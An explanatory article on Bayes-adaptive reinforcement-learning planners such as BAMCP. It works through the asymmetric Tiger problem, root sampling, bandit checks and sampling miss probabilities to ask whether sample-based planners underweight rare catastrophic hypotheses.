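# Do sample-based Bayes-adaptive planners underweight rare catastrophic hypotheses?

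## What does a Bayes-optimal agent do about a possible catastrophe?

Bayes-adaptive planning is a way for an agent, or decision-maker, to choose actions when it only partly knows the rules of its environment. The agent assigns a probability to each of its hypotheses about how the environment works and revises those probabilities as it sees the results of its actions. It then looks for the plan with the highest expected reward across all the hypotheses, taking into account what it will learn along the way. The idea grew out of control theory around 1960 and is now part of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act from reward.

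Suppose that, under a hypothesis with a 1% probability, an attractive action leads to ruin. An agent that calculated exactly would give that hypothesis its full 1% weight and might well avoid the action. But almost no practical planner calculates exactly. Planners sample hypotheses at random, look only a limited number of steps ahead, or keep a simplified record of what they believe, and any of these shortcuts could lose an improbable but catastrophic hypothesis. To tell whether they do, we first need to know what the exact calculation recommends.

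### From a known environment to an unknown one

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action) and a reward for each state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is its expected return. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) defines the return of a task without a fixed end as the sum of all its rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.95, a reward twenty steps away is multiplied by about 0.36.

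An agent that knows the transition table can in principle work out the best policy before it moves. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, take the case where it does not, and treat the table itself as the unknown quantity. The agent begins with a prior, a probability for each possible model m of the environment. After a history h of states and actions, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

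Pr(m | h) ∝ Pr(h | m) · Pr(m)

The agent shifts weight toward models under which the observed history was more likely. A model with a prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes.

The next move is to make the agent's knowledge part of the state. Write ⟨s, h⟩ for the physical state s together with the history h so far. In this enlarged problem, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process or BAMDP, every action changes both where the agent is and what it knows. For a finite set of models the transition probabilities are

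P⁺(⟨s, h⟩, a, ⟨s′, has′⟩) = Σₘ Pr(m | h) · Pₘ(s, a, s′)

where has′ is the old history with the new action and state added at the end. (Guez and colleagues write an integral, since models can form a continuum.) In words: take every model's prediction of what comes next, and average the predictions using the posterior probabilities as weights.

The enlarged problem has no unknown rules, because even though the agent is uncertain about the environment, it knows its own beliefs and how Bayes' rule will change them. So the ordinary theory of MDPs applies, and an optimal policy exists. This is called the Bayes-optimal policy, and it has the highest expected return under the agent's prior. The formulation has been stable for two decades. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) still uses it, with the belief in place of the history.

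Acting optimally in the BAMDP also settles how much to explore. The best attainable value satisfies

V\*(s, h) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P⁺(⟨s, h⟩, a, ⟨s′, has′⟩) · V\*(s′, has′) ]

The first term is the agent's immediate reward. The second contains the value at the longer history has′, which already includes any better choices the new information allows. An experiment that sacrifices immediate reward is worth doing when it raises those later values by more than the reward lost, so the agent needs no separate exploration bonus.

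*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives an example in which a caterpillar hatches on a weed that offers guaranteed food. A neighbouring bush has better food with probability 0.1 and is otherwise empty, and going to look uses energy. If the discount factor γ is high enough, the Bayes-optimal policy is to go, because finding better food would benefit the caterpillar for the rest of its life, while finding the bush empty would waste only the trip there and back. At low γ, the optimal policy is to stay and eat. The agent's best action can therefore depend on a hypothesis it thinks is probably false.

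A catastrophe hypothesis works the same way with the sign reversed. It is a model of the environment, given low probability, in which some action leads to a very large or irrecoverable loss. (The caterpillar's test is cheap because it can walk back from the bush. Walking back from ruin is harder, which is why the agent needs some safer source of information.) Lidayan and colleagues show that the expected return of any policy in the BAMDP equals the average of its returns in the individual MDPs, with the prior as weights:

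J(π) = Σₘ Pr(m) · Jₘ(π)

A Bayes-optimal agent weights the loss from a possible catastrophe by its probability. A loss of 10,000 at probability 0.01 lowers a policy's expected value by 100, as much as a certain loss of 100 would. The agent does not ignore a hypothesis just because its probability is below some threshold.

Even a permanent loss is finite in that sum, because rewards are bounded, as Guez and colleagues assume, and future rewards are discounted. For an agent that receives a reward of 1 per step, losing all future reward is a loss of 1/(1 − γ), or only 20 at γ = 0.95. A designer who thinks ruin is worse than that has to add the extra loss to the reward function.

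### The asymmetric Tiger problem

In the Tiger problem, which Kaelbling et al. (1998) used to illustrate planning with incomplete information, an agent faces two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a reward is behind the other. The agent can open either door or listen, which has a reward of −1 and gives the correct side 85 per cent of the time. In the original version, the tiger is equally likely to be on either side, and the reward is +10 for opening the right door and −100 for opening the wrong one.

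*Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2016) uses an asymmetric version of the problem, in which the tiger is behind the right door with probability only 0.01. Opening that door gives a reward of +10 if it is safe and −10,000 if it is not. Listening works as before, and the task resets once the agent opens a door. Opening the left door at the start gives an average reward of about −98.9 because the tiger is almost certainly behind it, so the choice that matters is between opening the right door and listening.

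Let p be the probability that the tiger is on the right. The expected immediate reward of opening the right door is

10(1 − p) − 10,000p = 10 − 10,010p

The expected reward of opening at once is zero at the break-even probability, p = 10/10,010, or about 0.001. The prior of 0.01 is about ten times that, so the expected reward is −90.1. An agent that acted only on the most probable state would open the door anyway and expect +10. Kaelbling et al. reject this way of representing belief as insufficient in general, because an agent has to take its own degree of uncertainty into account.

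If the agent now listens, it hears the tiger on the left with probability 0.99 × 0.85 + 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.843. This is the posterior-weighted average from the BAMDP equation, taken over two possibilities. Each such reassuring observation multiplies the odds of a tiger on the right by 0.15/0.85, cutting them by a factor of nearly six.

| Reassuring observations | Probability of a tiger on the right | Expected immediate reward of opening |
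|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | −90.1 |
| 1 | 0.00178 | −7.8 |
| 2 | 0.00031 | +6.9 |
| 3 | 0.00006 | +9.4 |

If the first observation is alarming instead, p rises to about 0.054 and the expected reward of opening falls to roughly −532.

Listening doesn't move the tiger, so it is useful only because it allows a better choice later. Lidayan and colleagues call this component of a BAMDP state's value the value of information. Consider a single round, ignoring discounting, in which the agent listens twice at a total penalty of 2, opens the right door if both observations suggest the tiger is on the left, and otherwise leaves. (The actual task has no exit, but allowing one simplifies the calculation.) If the tiger is on the left, the plan's expected reward is 0.7225 × 10 − 2, or about 5.2. If the tiger is on the right, the probability of two misleading observations is 0.0225, and the expected reward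 is about −227. Weighted by the prior, the plan's expected reward is about +2.9, compared with −90.1 for opening the right door immediately.

In the 99 per cent of cases where the right door was safe all along, the careful plan gives up nearly 5 points. Guez and colleagues note that, in any particular environment, the Bayes-optimal policy can expect at most what an agent that knew the truth would get. The careful plan ranks above opening at once only because of the remaining one per cent. The error to look for in an approximate planner is a reversal of this ranking, which happens if the catastrophe hypothesis is left out of the calculation. Opening at once then comes out at +10 and the careful plan at 5.2, and listening only wastes reward.

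The table does not show when the agent should stop listening. Suppose the agent has made two reassuring observations and, as before, can leave without penalty if a third is alarming. Without discounting, listening a third time and opening only if the observation is reassuring is worth about 7.0, slightly more than the 6.9 from opening immediately. At γ = 0.95 it is worth about 6.6, so opening immediately is better. In the actual task, the agent would keep listening after an alarming observation, and opening a door also starts a new round with its own rewards and dangers. Finding the exact stopping point therefore requires solving the full problem.

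Kaelbling et al. found the same sensitivity in the original version. When listening is 85 per cent reliable and the horizon is long, an agent that starts with no idea where the tiger is should listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. At 65 per cent reliability, it needs a margin of five. An agent with two steps left never opens a door on the first, because the reset would leave it with no information about where the tiger is on the second.

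The exact agent is cautious only in proportion to its prior and its losses. If it opens the right door after two reassuring observations, it will still meet the tiger about once in every 3,200 such openings, but opening it is still the optimal choice. If the penalty on the right door is 100 instead of 10,000, the break-even probability rises to about 0.09, and opening at once at the original prior is worth +8.9. If the penalty stays at 10,000 but the prior falls to 0.0005, opening at once has an expected reward of about +5. When the prior is too low or the reward function understates the damage, even exact computation will lead to a mistake. A planner that takes a risk therefore does not by itself show a defect in its approximation. Its choice should be compared with that of the exact calculation under the same prior and rewards.

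### A hidden tiger and an unknown model

Tiger is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the state and must infer it from observations. The agent knows all the rules but not where the tiger is. Much of the experimental evidence on rare catastrophes comes from problems of this kind, so it matters how closely they resemble problems in which the agent doesn't know the rules.

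*Estimation and Control Using Sampling-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how to turn a BAMDP into a POMDP by adding the model's unknown parameters to the state. The unknown model then becomes a hidden part of the state that never changes. Tiger can be converted in the other direction by treating "tiger on the left" and "tiger on the right" as two models of what the doors do. Because the tiger stays in place within a round, the agent is finding out which of two fixed models it faces. Kaelbling et al. show that the value of a fixed plan is the sum, over the hidden states, of each state's probability times the plan's value in that state. If the hidden states are models, this sum is Lidayan and colleagues' prior-weighted average.

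Tiger differs from a problem with an unknown but fixed model because the tiger moves after the agent opens a door, so the agent's knowledge goes out of date. If the tiger never moved, one safe opening would prove the right door permanently safe and bring +10 at every later step, a total of 200 at γ = 0.95. Because of this lasting benefit, opening would break even at a probability of about 0.02 instead of 0.001. Even at the prior of 0.01, it would be worth about +100, though listening first would still be better. The break-even figure of 0.001 therefore applies only to Tiger. The belief update and the probability-weighted sum do carry over to other problems, and approximate planners replace these two steps.

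### Why planners approximate

Tiger is small enough to solve. Its belief is a single number, and Luo and colleagues obtained an optimal policy for comparison by running SARSOP, a program that computes POMDP policies in advance. Problems of practical size are much harder. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), if any state of the environment can follow any other, an environment with |S| states leads to |S|ᵗ reachable BAMDP states at a horizon of t steps, one for each possible sequence of states. For five states and twenty steps, this is about 95 trillion. Some of these sequences leave the agent with the same belief, because the belief depends on how often each transition occurred and not on the order. Guez and colleagues note that merging them makes the problem considerably smaller, but their own planner gained little from it. The tree of possible futures in a POMDP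 grows in a similar way, because every action and observation adds branches. Even for Tiger, with three actions and two observations, a tree ten steps deep has about 60 million nodes at its lowest level.

Besides covering a large tree, a direct search has to compute a new belief at each node it reaches. Guez and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation for all but the simplest priors. It may involve an integral over every model the agent considers possible. *EUBRL* (2025) concludes that agents must generally approximate Bayes-optimal behaviour because there are so many belief states and beliefs must be updated repeatedly.

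Three approximations matter for rare catastrophes. The first is sampling, in which a planner draws models at random from the posterior and averages over the draws. BAMCP, the tree-search planner of Guez and colleagues, draws one model for each simulated run into the future. A hypothesis with a probability of 0.01 will then turn up in about one draw in a hundred, and may not turn up at all in a small batch.

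Planners may also use short horizons. A full forward search examines every possible future up to some depth d and assigns a default value to everything beyond it. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* describes this search as feasible only over a very short horizon for most problems, because the number of nodes grows as |S|ᵈ. How much a loss beyond depth d counts in the plan then depends on the default value.

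Planners may also use simplified beliefs. *EUBRL* describes one version that replaces the set of models with a single average model and holds the belief fixed during planning, so the plan ignores later learning. Another version, the variational belief, fits a simple family of distributions to the true posterior. A rare hypothesis might lose its weight in that fitting, before planning begins. Planners often use several shortcuts together. BAMCP samples its models and also cuts off each simulation at a certain depth, and *VariBASed* (2026) combines variational beliefs with planning by random sampling, so a single planner can miss a rare catastrophe for more than one reason.

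## Does root sampling change the weight of a rare hypothesis?

Guez and colleagues prove that root sampling in Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP) gives a catastrophe hypothesis the right weight. BAMCP draws one model for each simulation (an imagined run into the future) and keeps it until the run ends, even though a real agent would revise its beliefs after every observation.

### One simulation, step by step

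BAMCP records its simulations in a tree. The root is the agent's present situation, and each node below it stands for one possible history h of actions and states. The planner counts its visits to each node, N(h). For each action a at that node, it also records the number of times it has tried the action, N(h, a), and the average return that followed, Q(h, a).

1. The planner draws one model from the agent's current posterior. It does this at the root and nowhere else, hence the name root sampling.
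2. It moves down the tree. At each node it picks the action with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c√(log N(h) / N(h, a)), and it draws the next state from the model of step 1. This selection rule is UCT. The second term is a bonus for actions the planner has rarely tried, and the exploration constant c sets its size.
3. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, it adds one node.
4. From there it plays on under the same model with a simple rule, the rollout policy, until discounting has made any further reward negligible.
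5. It goes back up the path and updates the average return of each action it took in the tree.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average return at the root, ignoring the bonus. It then observes the actual outcome, updates its posterior once and searches again.

A catastrophe enters the plan at step 5. In the asymmetric Tiger problem, where the tiger is behind the right door with probability 0.01, suppose that 99 simulations have opened that door and received +10 each (counting only the immediate reward). If the hundredth draws the model with the tiger on the right, its return of −10,000 brings the average down to −90.1, which equals the expected reward under the prior. The catastrophe hypothesis's weight in the plan is the share of simulations that drew it, because BAMCP stores no separate weight for it.

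### What belief updates in the tree would cost

The direct alternative to root sampling is to run UCT on the BAMDP itself and compute a new belief at every node, which Guez and colleagues call BA-UCT. Updating the belief takes little compute if the agent's belief about each action is just a tally of which states have followed it, since each update only adds one to a count.

A much harder test problem in the BAMCP paper is an infinite grid in which every row and every column has its own unknown parameter. The chance of a reward in a cell is the product of its row and column parameters, so looking at one cell tells the agent something about all the other cells in that row and column. The posterior over these parameters has no simple formula, so it is approximated with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws samples by a long random walk through the possible parameter values. BA-UCT would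 have to repeat such a calculation throughout the tree, whereas BAMCP needs it only at the root.

According to *Better Optimism By Bayes* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2014), running K simulations of T steps each with root sampling takes on the order of K draws from the posterior and one belief update. Updating the belief during each simulation takes on the order of T × K draws and many updates. For 10,000 simulations of 50 steps, root sampling takes roughly 10,000 draws, compared with 500,000 with updates during each simulation.

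Drawing even one complete model of a large environment can take a lot of computation, because the model has a great many transition probabilities, and a simulation uses few of them. BAMCP therefore samples lazily, drawing a transition probability only when the simulation first uses it, conditional on those already drawn for that run. In a maze with 264 states, this made the planner 35 times faster. Lazy sampling is necessary in the infinite grid, because a complete model would have infinitely many parameters.

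Lazy sampling does not change the probabilities. By the chain rule, drawing the parts of a model one after another, each conditional on the earlier ones, gives the same distribution as drawing them all together. Once a simulation samples a door as deadly, the door stays deadly for the rest of that simulation.

### The lemma

Write P̃ₕ(m) for the proportion of model m among the draws that arrive at history h, averaged over all the ways the sampling could go. The result that Guez and colleagues prove has two parts. BAMCP generates every history with the same probability as BA-UCT would under the same policy, and at every node

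P̃ₕ(m) = Pr(m | h)

So the models that reach a node are already in the proportions Bayes' rule would give, even though the planner never applied the rule there.

The proof is by induction on the length of the history. At the root the claim holds by construction, because the planner draws from the posterior. Now suppose it holds at some history h that ends in state s. The planner picks an action a. If that choice depends only on h, it affects all models alike and their proportions stay the same. The planner then draws the next state s′ from the model of the current run, so a draw of model m continues to s′ with probability Pₘ(s, a, s′). The proportion of m at the new node is therefore

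P̃ₕₐₛ′(m) ∝ Pr(m | h) · Pₘ(s, a, s′)

The right-hand side is Bayes' rule for the observation s′. Summing the same product over the models gives the probability of reaching s′, which matches the BAMDP's transition probability P⁺. Both parts of the claim therefore hold at the next step and, by induction, at every later step in the tree.

In Tiger, with its two door arrangements treated as two models, one can simply count. Suppose the planner runs 10,000 simulations, all of which begin by listening, and that those with a reassuring result (the tiger heard on the left) listen again. On average the draws divide up like this:

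| Imagined observations | Draws with the tiger on the left | Draws with the tiger on the right | Share on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,900 | 100 | 0.01 |
| One reassuring | 8,415 | 15 | 0.00178 |
| Two reassuring | 7,153 | 2.25 | 0.00031 |
| One alarming | 1,485 | 85 | 0.054 |

Listening harms nobody, but the first reassuring observation leaves only 15 of the 100 catastrophe draws on that branch. The other 85 are at the alarming node, where they make up 5.4 per cent of the draws and count strongly against opening the right door. All the shares equal the exact posteriors for the same observations.

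Guez and colleagues stress that root sampling differs from planning with the average model, which would keep the chance of a tiger on the right at 0.01 at every node.

UCT satisfies the condition on actions because it chooses them using averages and counts from earlier simulations, which the current draw has not influenced. A planner that chose the best action for the model it had just drawn would violate the condition. It would open the left door whenever the drawn model put the tiger on the right, and the right door only when the tiger was on the left. Its simulated return for opening the right door would average +10 however many simulations it ran, because it would never simulate opening that door with the tiger behind it.

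Rollouts could introduce a milder form of this mistake. Guez and colleagues mention rollout policies that depend on the sampled model as a possible refinement, and the only drawback they give is extra computation. But such a policy would use knowledge that the real agent won't have. In Tiger, it would always open the safe door without listening, so the planner would overrate any position where a rollout begins.

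### Where the lemma comes from and where it stops holding

*Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) introduced root sampling as part of POMCP (Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning). POMCP plans for an agent that knows the rules but cannot see the state, so it samples a hidden state at the root, whereas BAMCP samples a model. As in the proof for BAMCP, simulations that start from sampled states are shown to produce the same distribution of histories as a search that tracks the full belief.

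Silver and Veness prove this assuming the belief at the root is exactly right. In practice, POMCP represents that belief with a finite set of sampled states, called particles. After each real observation, it runs particles through a simulator and keeps those whose simulated observation matches the real one. The set approaches the true belief as it grows, but a small set can lose all its particles for a hypothesis that is still possible. The lemma doesn't correct this error, because root sampling preserves the weights at the root, including a weight that has wrongly become zero.

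*Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Katt, Oliehoek and Amato, 2017) presents BA-POMCP, a planner for agents that can't observe the state directly and don't know the environment's dynamics. Its belief includes counts of how often each transition has occurred. The basic version draws a set of counts at the root and updates them during the simulation. A faster version uses the counts to draw a complete model at the start of each simulation and keeps that model fixed throughout. Katt and colleagues prove that, as the number of simulations grows, the distribution of histories in the faster version converges to the distribution implied by the counts.

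A small example shows why. Suppose the counts for running a machine are 99 safe runs and one breakdown, so the chance of a breakdown on the next run is 1/100. If that run is safe, the updated chance is 1/101. Root sampling draws one breakdown rate at the start of each simulation and never revises it. But simulations with a high rate are more likely to break down on the first run, so the average rate among those that get through it safely is also 1/101. The lemma therefore holds for a continuous range of models as well as for two.

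Katt and colleagues also compared the versions on the classical Tiger problem, with an agent that initially underestimated the accuracy of listening, at 62.5 per cent. They averaged 10,000 runs with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 simulations per decision. The learning curves grouped by budget, and within each group sampling the model at the root made no difference. The tiger in this version is equally likely to be behind either door, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare events. The results are consistent with the theory that the budget matters and root sampling itself doesn't.

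*Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner derived from BAMCP that drops root sampling. It plans with several models learned from a fixed set of recorded data, in problems with continuous states and actions. In such problems, almost every simulated step would lead to a new state, so the tree would never get deeper. The planner therefore uses progressive widening. It keeps a short list of next states after each action, adds to the list only as visits accumulate, and otherwise returns to the least visited state on the list.

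Chen and colleagues restate the lemma for the original BAMCP and point out that it fails here, because the next state no longer comes from the drawn model's own distribution. Tiger shows how large the resulting error could be. Suppose a planner with root sampling has already listed both results of listening and now alternates between them. Half of all draws go to each node, whichever door the tiger is behind, so the share with the tiger on the right stays at 1 per cent at both. That share is nearly six times too high after a reassuring observation and more than five times too low after an alarming one. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by updating the belief explicitly whenever they add a next state. With a handful of learned models, this only means reweighting a short list of probabilities.

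Root sampling in BAMCP does not bias the weight of a catastrophe hypothesis in either direction, provided that the posterior at the root is right, actions depend only on the history, and each next state comes from the drawn model. If BAMCP still underweights a catastrophe, the cause must be too few simulations or an error in another part of the planner. The lemma is about averages over the random draws, so a short search may still never draw a catastrophe hypothesis.

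### Does the search find the right action in the end?

Even with correct proportions at the nodes, the planner must also find the best action at every later step to choose correctly. Guez and colleagues prove that as the number of simulations grows, BAMCP's value at the root converges in probability to within ε/(1 − γ) of the Bayes-optimal value, where ε is the precision at which the planner cuts off a simulation. At γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the remaining error is at most 0.2.

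The theorem requires a suitable exploration constant, for example c > Rmax/(1 − γ), where Rmax is the largest possible reward. The paper's experiments used c = 3 throughout, although in the maze, where a visit to the goal can bring a reward of 3, this bound would require c > 60 at γ = 0.95. The results were good and hardly changed at other values of c between 0.5 and 5, so the condition may be stricter than ordinary problems need.

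A rare catastrophe makes the gap much wider. If Rmax must cover losses as well as gains, c must exceed 200,000 in the asymmetric Tiger problem. Katt and colleagues set c to the horizon times the range of rewards, which would give about the same value at their horizon of 20. With a bonus that large, the planner tries all actions almost equally often for a very long time and loses much of the efficiency of tree search.

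The proof also has a gap. Guez and colleagues use their lemma to carry over Kocsis and Szepesvári's earlier convergence proof for UCT, but Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) found that earlier proof incomplete in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*. It relies on the average return at each node settling down exponentially fast, which is unlikely because the returns at an inner node come from a deeper search that is itself still changing. Shah and colleagues replace the logarithmic bonus with one proportional to N(h)^¼ / N(h, a)^½. They prove that this version converges, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of simulations, apart from a remainder due to the estimates at the leaves.

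That repair does not apply directly to BAMCP. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), the analysis by Shah and colleagues covers deterministic environments, and Cömer and colleagues (2025) later extended it to random ones. A BAMDP is nearly always random from the agent's point of view, because an agent that doesn't know the model can't be sure of the next state, even if every candidate model is deterministic. BAMCP would therefore need both the new bonus and the later extension. The lemma about weights needs neither, because it holds for any rule that chooses actions from the history.

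For the original algorithm, Guez and colleagues state that UCT has no finite-time bounds on regret, the reward lost by comparison with the best choice. They add that a badly arranged problem can mislead it for long periods, and *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (2024) shows how extreme the delay can be. A designer therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether 10,000 simulations are enough for a particular danger.

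### A check against exact solutions

A multi-armed bandit offers the agent several options, or arms, with unknown chances of a reward, and the agent pulls one arm per step. The physical situation never changes, so planning is entirely about what the agent will learn. If the arms are independent and future rewards are discounted, the exact Bayes-optimal choice is easy to compute, because it is the arm with the highest Gittins index.

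*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains the index as a way to compare each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. Its first example uses closed boxes that cost 1 to open. One box holds 14 or nothing, with equal chances. An agent that already had a sure 12 would gain ½ × 2 − 1 = 0 on average by opening it, so the box's index is 12. Another box holds 18 with a chance of one in five and is otherwise empty, which gives it an index of 13. The agent should open this second box first, even though it holds 3.6 on average and the first holds 7. For a bandit arm, the index is the sure reward per step at which the agent would be indifferent between taking that reward forever and trying the arm with the option of switching later.

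Guez and colleagues gave BAMCP a choice between a sure reward of 0.5 per step and an arm that paid 1 with an unknown probability, at γ = 0.95. They varied the agent's belief about the arm, ran the planner 50 times for each belief at four budgets, and counted how often it agreed with the Gittins index. They report that the planner converged to the Bayes-optimal decision, but slowly where the two options were nearly equal.

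One example of a near tie is a belief equivalent to 17 successes and 19 failures. The arm's average chance of success is then about 0.47, and an agent that went by this average would take the sure reward. Trying the arm is slightly better (its Gittins index is 0.5044) because the agent can drop it if it does badly. The two choices have values of 10.088 and 10.0836. A planner needs very many simulations to detect this difference, but choosing wrongly loses only 0.0044.

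Near ties are harder to resolve by sampling when one of the options carries a small risk of catastrophe. After two reassuring observations in the asymmetric Tiger problem, opening the right door has an expected immediate reward of +6.9, and listening once more before deciding is worth nearly the same. Each pull in the bandit returns 0 or 1, but the +6.9 in Tiger is an average over returns of +10 and, about one time in 3,200, −10,000. These returns have a standard deviation of roughly 177, and the planner has to estimate their average from the draws it happens to get.

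## How many simulations before a rare catastrophe affects the choice?

On average, root sampling draws a catastrophe hypothesis in proportion to its posterior weight p, but a planner has to choose after one batch of n draws. If the hypothesis is missing from that batch, the agent plans as though it had ruled the catastrophe out. How often this happens depends on p and n.

### The miss probability

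Each draw misses the catastrophe hypothesis with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so the probability that all n of them miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

In the asymmetric Tiger problem, the probability p that the tiger is on the right starts at 0.01. A batch of 100 draws therefore contains, on average, one draw with the tiger on the right, but 37 per cent of batches contain none, so the miss probability is 37 per cent.

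To bring the miss probability down to some chosen level δ, a planner needs about

n ≈ ln(1/δ) / p

draws. At the prior of 0.01 that means 299 draws for a miss probability of 5 per cent, 459 for 1 per cent and 688 for 0.1 per cent. Extra certainty is fairly cheap, since each further factor of ten takes about 230 more draws. Rarer hypotheses are expensive, because halving p doubles the number needed.

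The next table gives the miss probability at the prior and after one reassuring observation, which lowers p to 0.00178. These values are calculated, not measured on a running planner.

| Draws that open the right door | Miss probability at the prior | Miss probability after one reassuring observation |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.725 | 0.945 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.837 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.410 |
| 1,000 | under 0.0001 | 0.168 |
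| 2,000 | under 0.0001 | 0.028 |

Luo and colleagues gave their planners 500 draws in this problem. With that many, the agent seems safe at the prior, but after one reassuring observation it fails to sample the tiger 41 per cent of the time. The observation makes each draw nearly six times less likely to include the tiger, but the door is still not worth opening because the expected reward is −7.8.

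The n in these formulas counts only the draws that reach the action being evaluated. A BAMCP simulation that begins by listening provides no information about opening the door immediately. If only 50 of 500 simulations open the right door, the miss probability at the prior is 0.61, rather than the 0.007 that 500 such simulations would give.

Some planners avoid this problem at the first step. *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner for partially observable problems that draws a fixed set of scenarios. Each scenario consists of a hidden state, which plays the role of the unknown model in a BAMDP, and a list of random numbers that determine every later chance event. A fully built DESPOT tree includes every action under every scenario, so 500 scenarios give 500 draws for each first action. Deeper nodes have fewer draws, because each holds only the scenarios whose simulated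 observations lead to it. Out of 500 scenarios drawn from the Tiger prior, an average of 0.75 put the tiger on the right and still produce a reassuring first observation, and 47 per cent of batches contain no such scenario.

### An estimate that is right on average and usually wrong

If k of the n draws are tiger draws, the catastrophe's weight in the plan is k/n, which averages p over many batches. With 32 draws, however, the weight can only be 0, 1/32 (about 0.03), 2/32 and so on, none of which is near 0.01.

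| Tiger draws among 32 | Share of batches | Estimated weight | Estimated reward for opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.5% | 0 | +10 |
| 1 | 23.4% | 0.031 | −303 |
| 2 or more | 4.1% | 0.063 or more | −616 or less |

The true expected reward is −90.1, which is also the average of the estimates across batches. But the door appears harmless in nearly three-quarters of the batches and at least three times as dangerous as it is in the rest.

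The usual measure of this scatter is the relative error, which is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true value. For a rare event it is about 1/√(np). At the Tiger prior it is about 180 per cent with 32 draws, 100 per cent with 100 and 45 per cent with 500. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) use the same formula for simulated crash tests in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, and calculate that estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million event with a relative error of 1 per cent takes 10 billion simulations. The same precision at the Tiger prior would take a million draws. Sampling the tiger at least once takes far fewer draws, since 459 are enough 99 times out of 100.

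If a batch misses the tiger, every return in it is +10, so the sample standard deviation is zero. A planner that computed an error bar from its own draws would therefore get zero, even though its estimate was off by 100 points.

Innes and Ramamoorthy had the same problem when they tested an automated braking system in a driving simulator. The car never crashed in 10,000 ordinary simulations, which gives an estimated crash probability of zero. With a second method, which steered the simulations toward failures and corrected for that bias, the estimate was about 5 in 10¹⁵. The estimate of zero was therefore very nearly right, but a system that crashed once in 100,000 runs would also have had about a 90% chance of completing 10,000 simulations without a crash.

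Rare losses also make it harder to compare actions that share the same danger. *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events* (Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer, 2017) uses a bandit with two arms that normally lose about 30 and 70 points. In the hardest version, each arm also has a 10 per cent chance of losing 1,000. The average losses are then 127 and 163, but the loss from a single pull has a standard deviation of nearly 300. After 100 pulls of each arm, the worse one would look better almost one time in five. Sampling error favours the riskier choice when a dangerous action competes with a safe one, as in Tiger, but not here, because both arms are equally dangerous.

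### When a single tiger draw is enough

With k tiger draws among n, the estimated reward for opening the right door is

10 − 10,010 × k/n

A single tiger draw in a batch of 500 lowers this estimate to −10. In any batch smaller than 1,001, one tiger makes the estimate negative, which is enough to deter the planner. With no tiger in the batch, listening looks like a waste and the agent opens the door. The decision depends entirely on whether the batch contains a tiger, so the probability of missing the tiger is also the probability of opening the door by mistake. Batches that exaggerate the danger do no harm at the prior, because the agent should stay away from the door anyway.

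Above 1,001 draws, one tiger no longer makes the estimate negative. This hardly matters at the prior, where a batch of that size contains about ten. After one reassuring observation it contains fewer than two. Even with 2,000 draws, the estimated reward for opening is then positive in about 13 per cent of batches, although only 3 per cent miss the tiger completely. (In some of these the planner would still choose to listen, because listening has value too.)

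Small samples can also make an agent too careful. After two reassuring observations, opening the right door is worth +6.9. A batch of 500 draws contains a tiger about 15 per cent of the time, which lowers the estimate to −10 or less, so the agent listens again when it should open the door. But this mistake loses only about 0.3 points at γ = 0.95, whereas opening at the prior loses 93 points compared with listening twice first.

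A less severe mistake can lose more overall if the agent makes it more often. With 500 draws, the agent opens at the prior so rarely that the expected loss per decision is only about 0.6 points. After one reassuring observation, opening is 13 points worse than listening once more, but the agent opens 41 per cent of the time, for an expected loss of about 5 points. At this sample size, most of the expected loss occurs when the probability of catastrophe is slightly above the break-even point, where the risk is still too high to accept but the catastrophe is too rare to sample reliably.

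### Choosing the action that looks best

Now suppose the agent faces ten tempting doors instead of one, each with its own separate 1 per cent chance of hiding a tiger and the same rewards, and the planner makes 100 draws for each. A given door looks harmless with probability 0.37. At least one of the ten looks harmless with probability 0.99, and the planner then chooses such a door because it has the highest estimate. With three doors, the probability is 0.75. Even with 500 draws per door, at least one of the ten looks harmless in about 6 per cent of searches, compared with 0.7 per cent for a single door.

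James Smith and Robert Winkler named this general effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. If someone estimates the value of several options without bias and picks the one with the highest estimate, the result will on average be disappointing. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Write V for an option's estimated value and μ for its true value. Then

V(chosen) − μ(chosen) ≥ V(chosen) − μ(best) ≥ V(best) − μ(best)

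The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than the best one, and the second because the chosen option has the highest estimate. The estimates are unbiased, so the last difference averages zero and the first averages zero or more.

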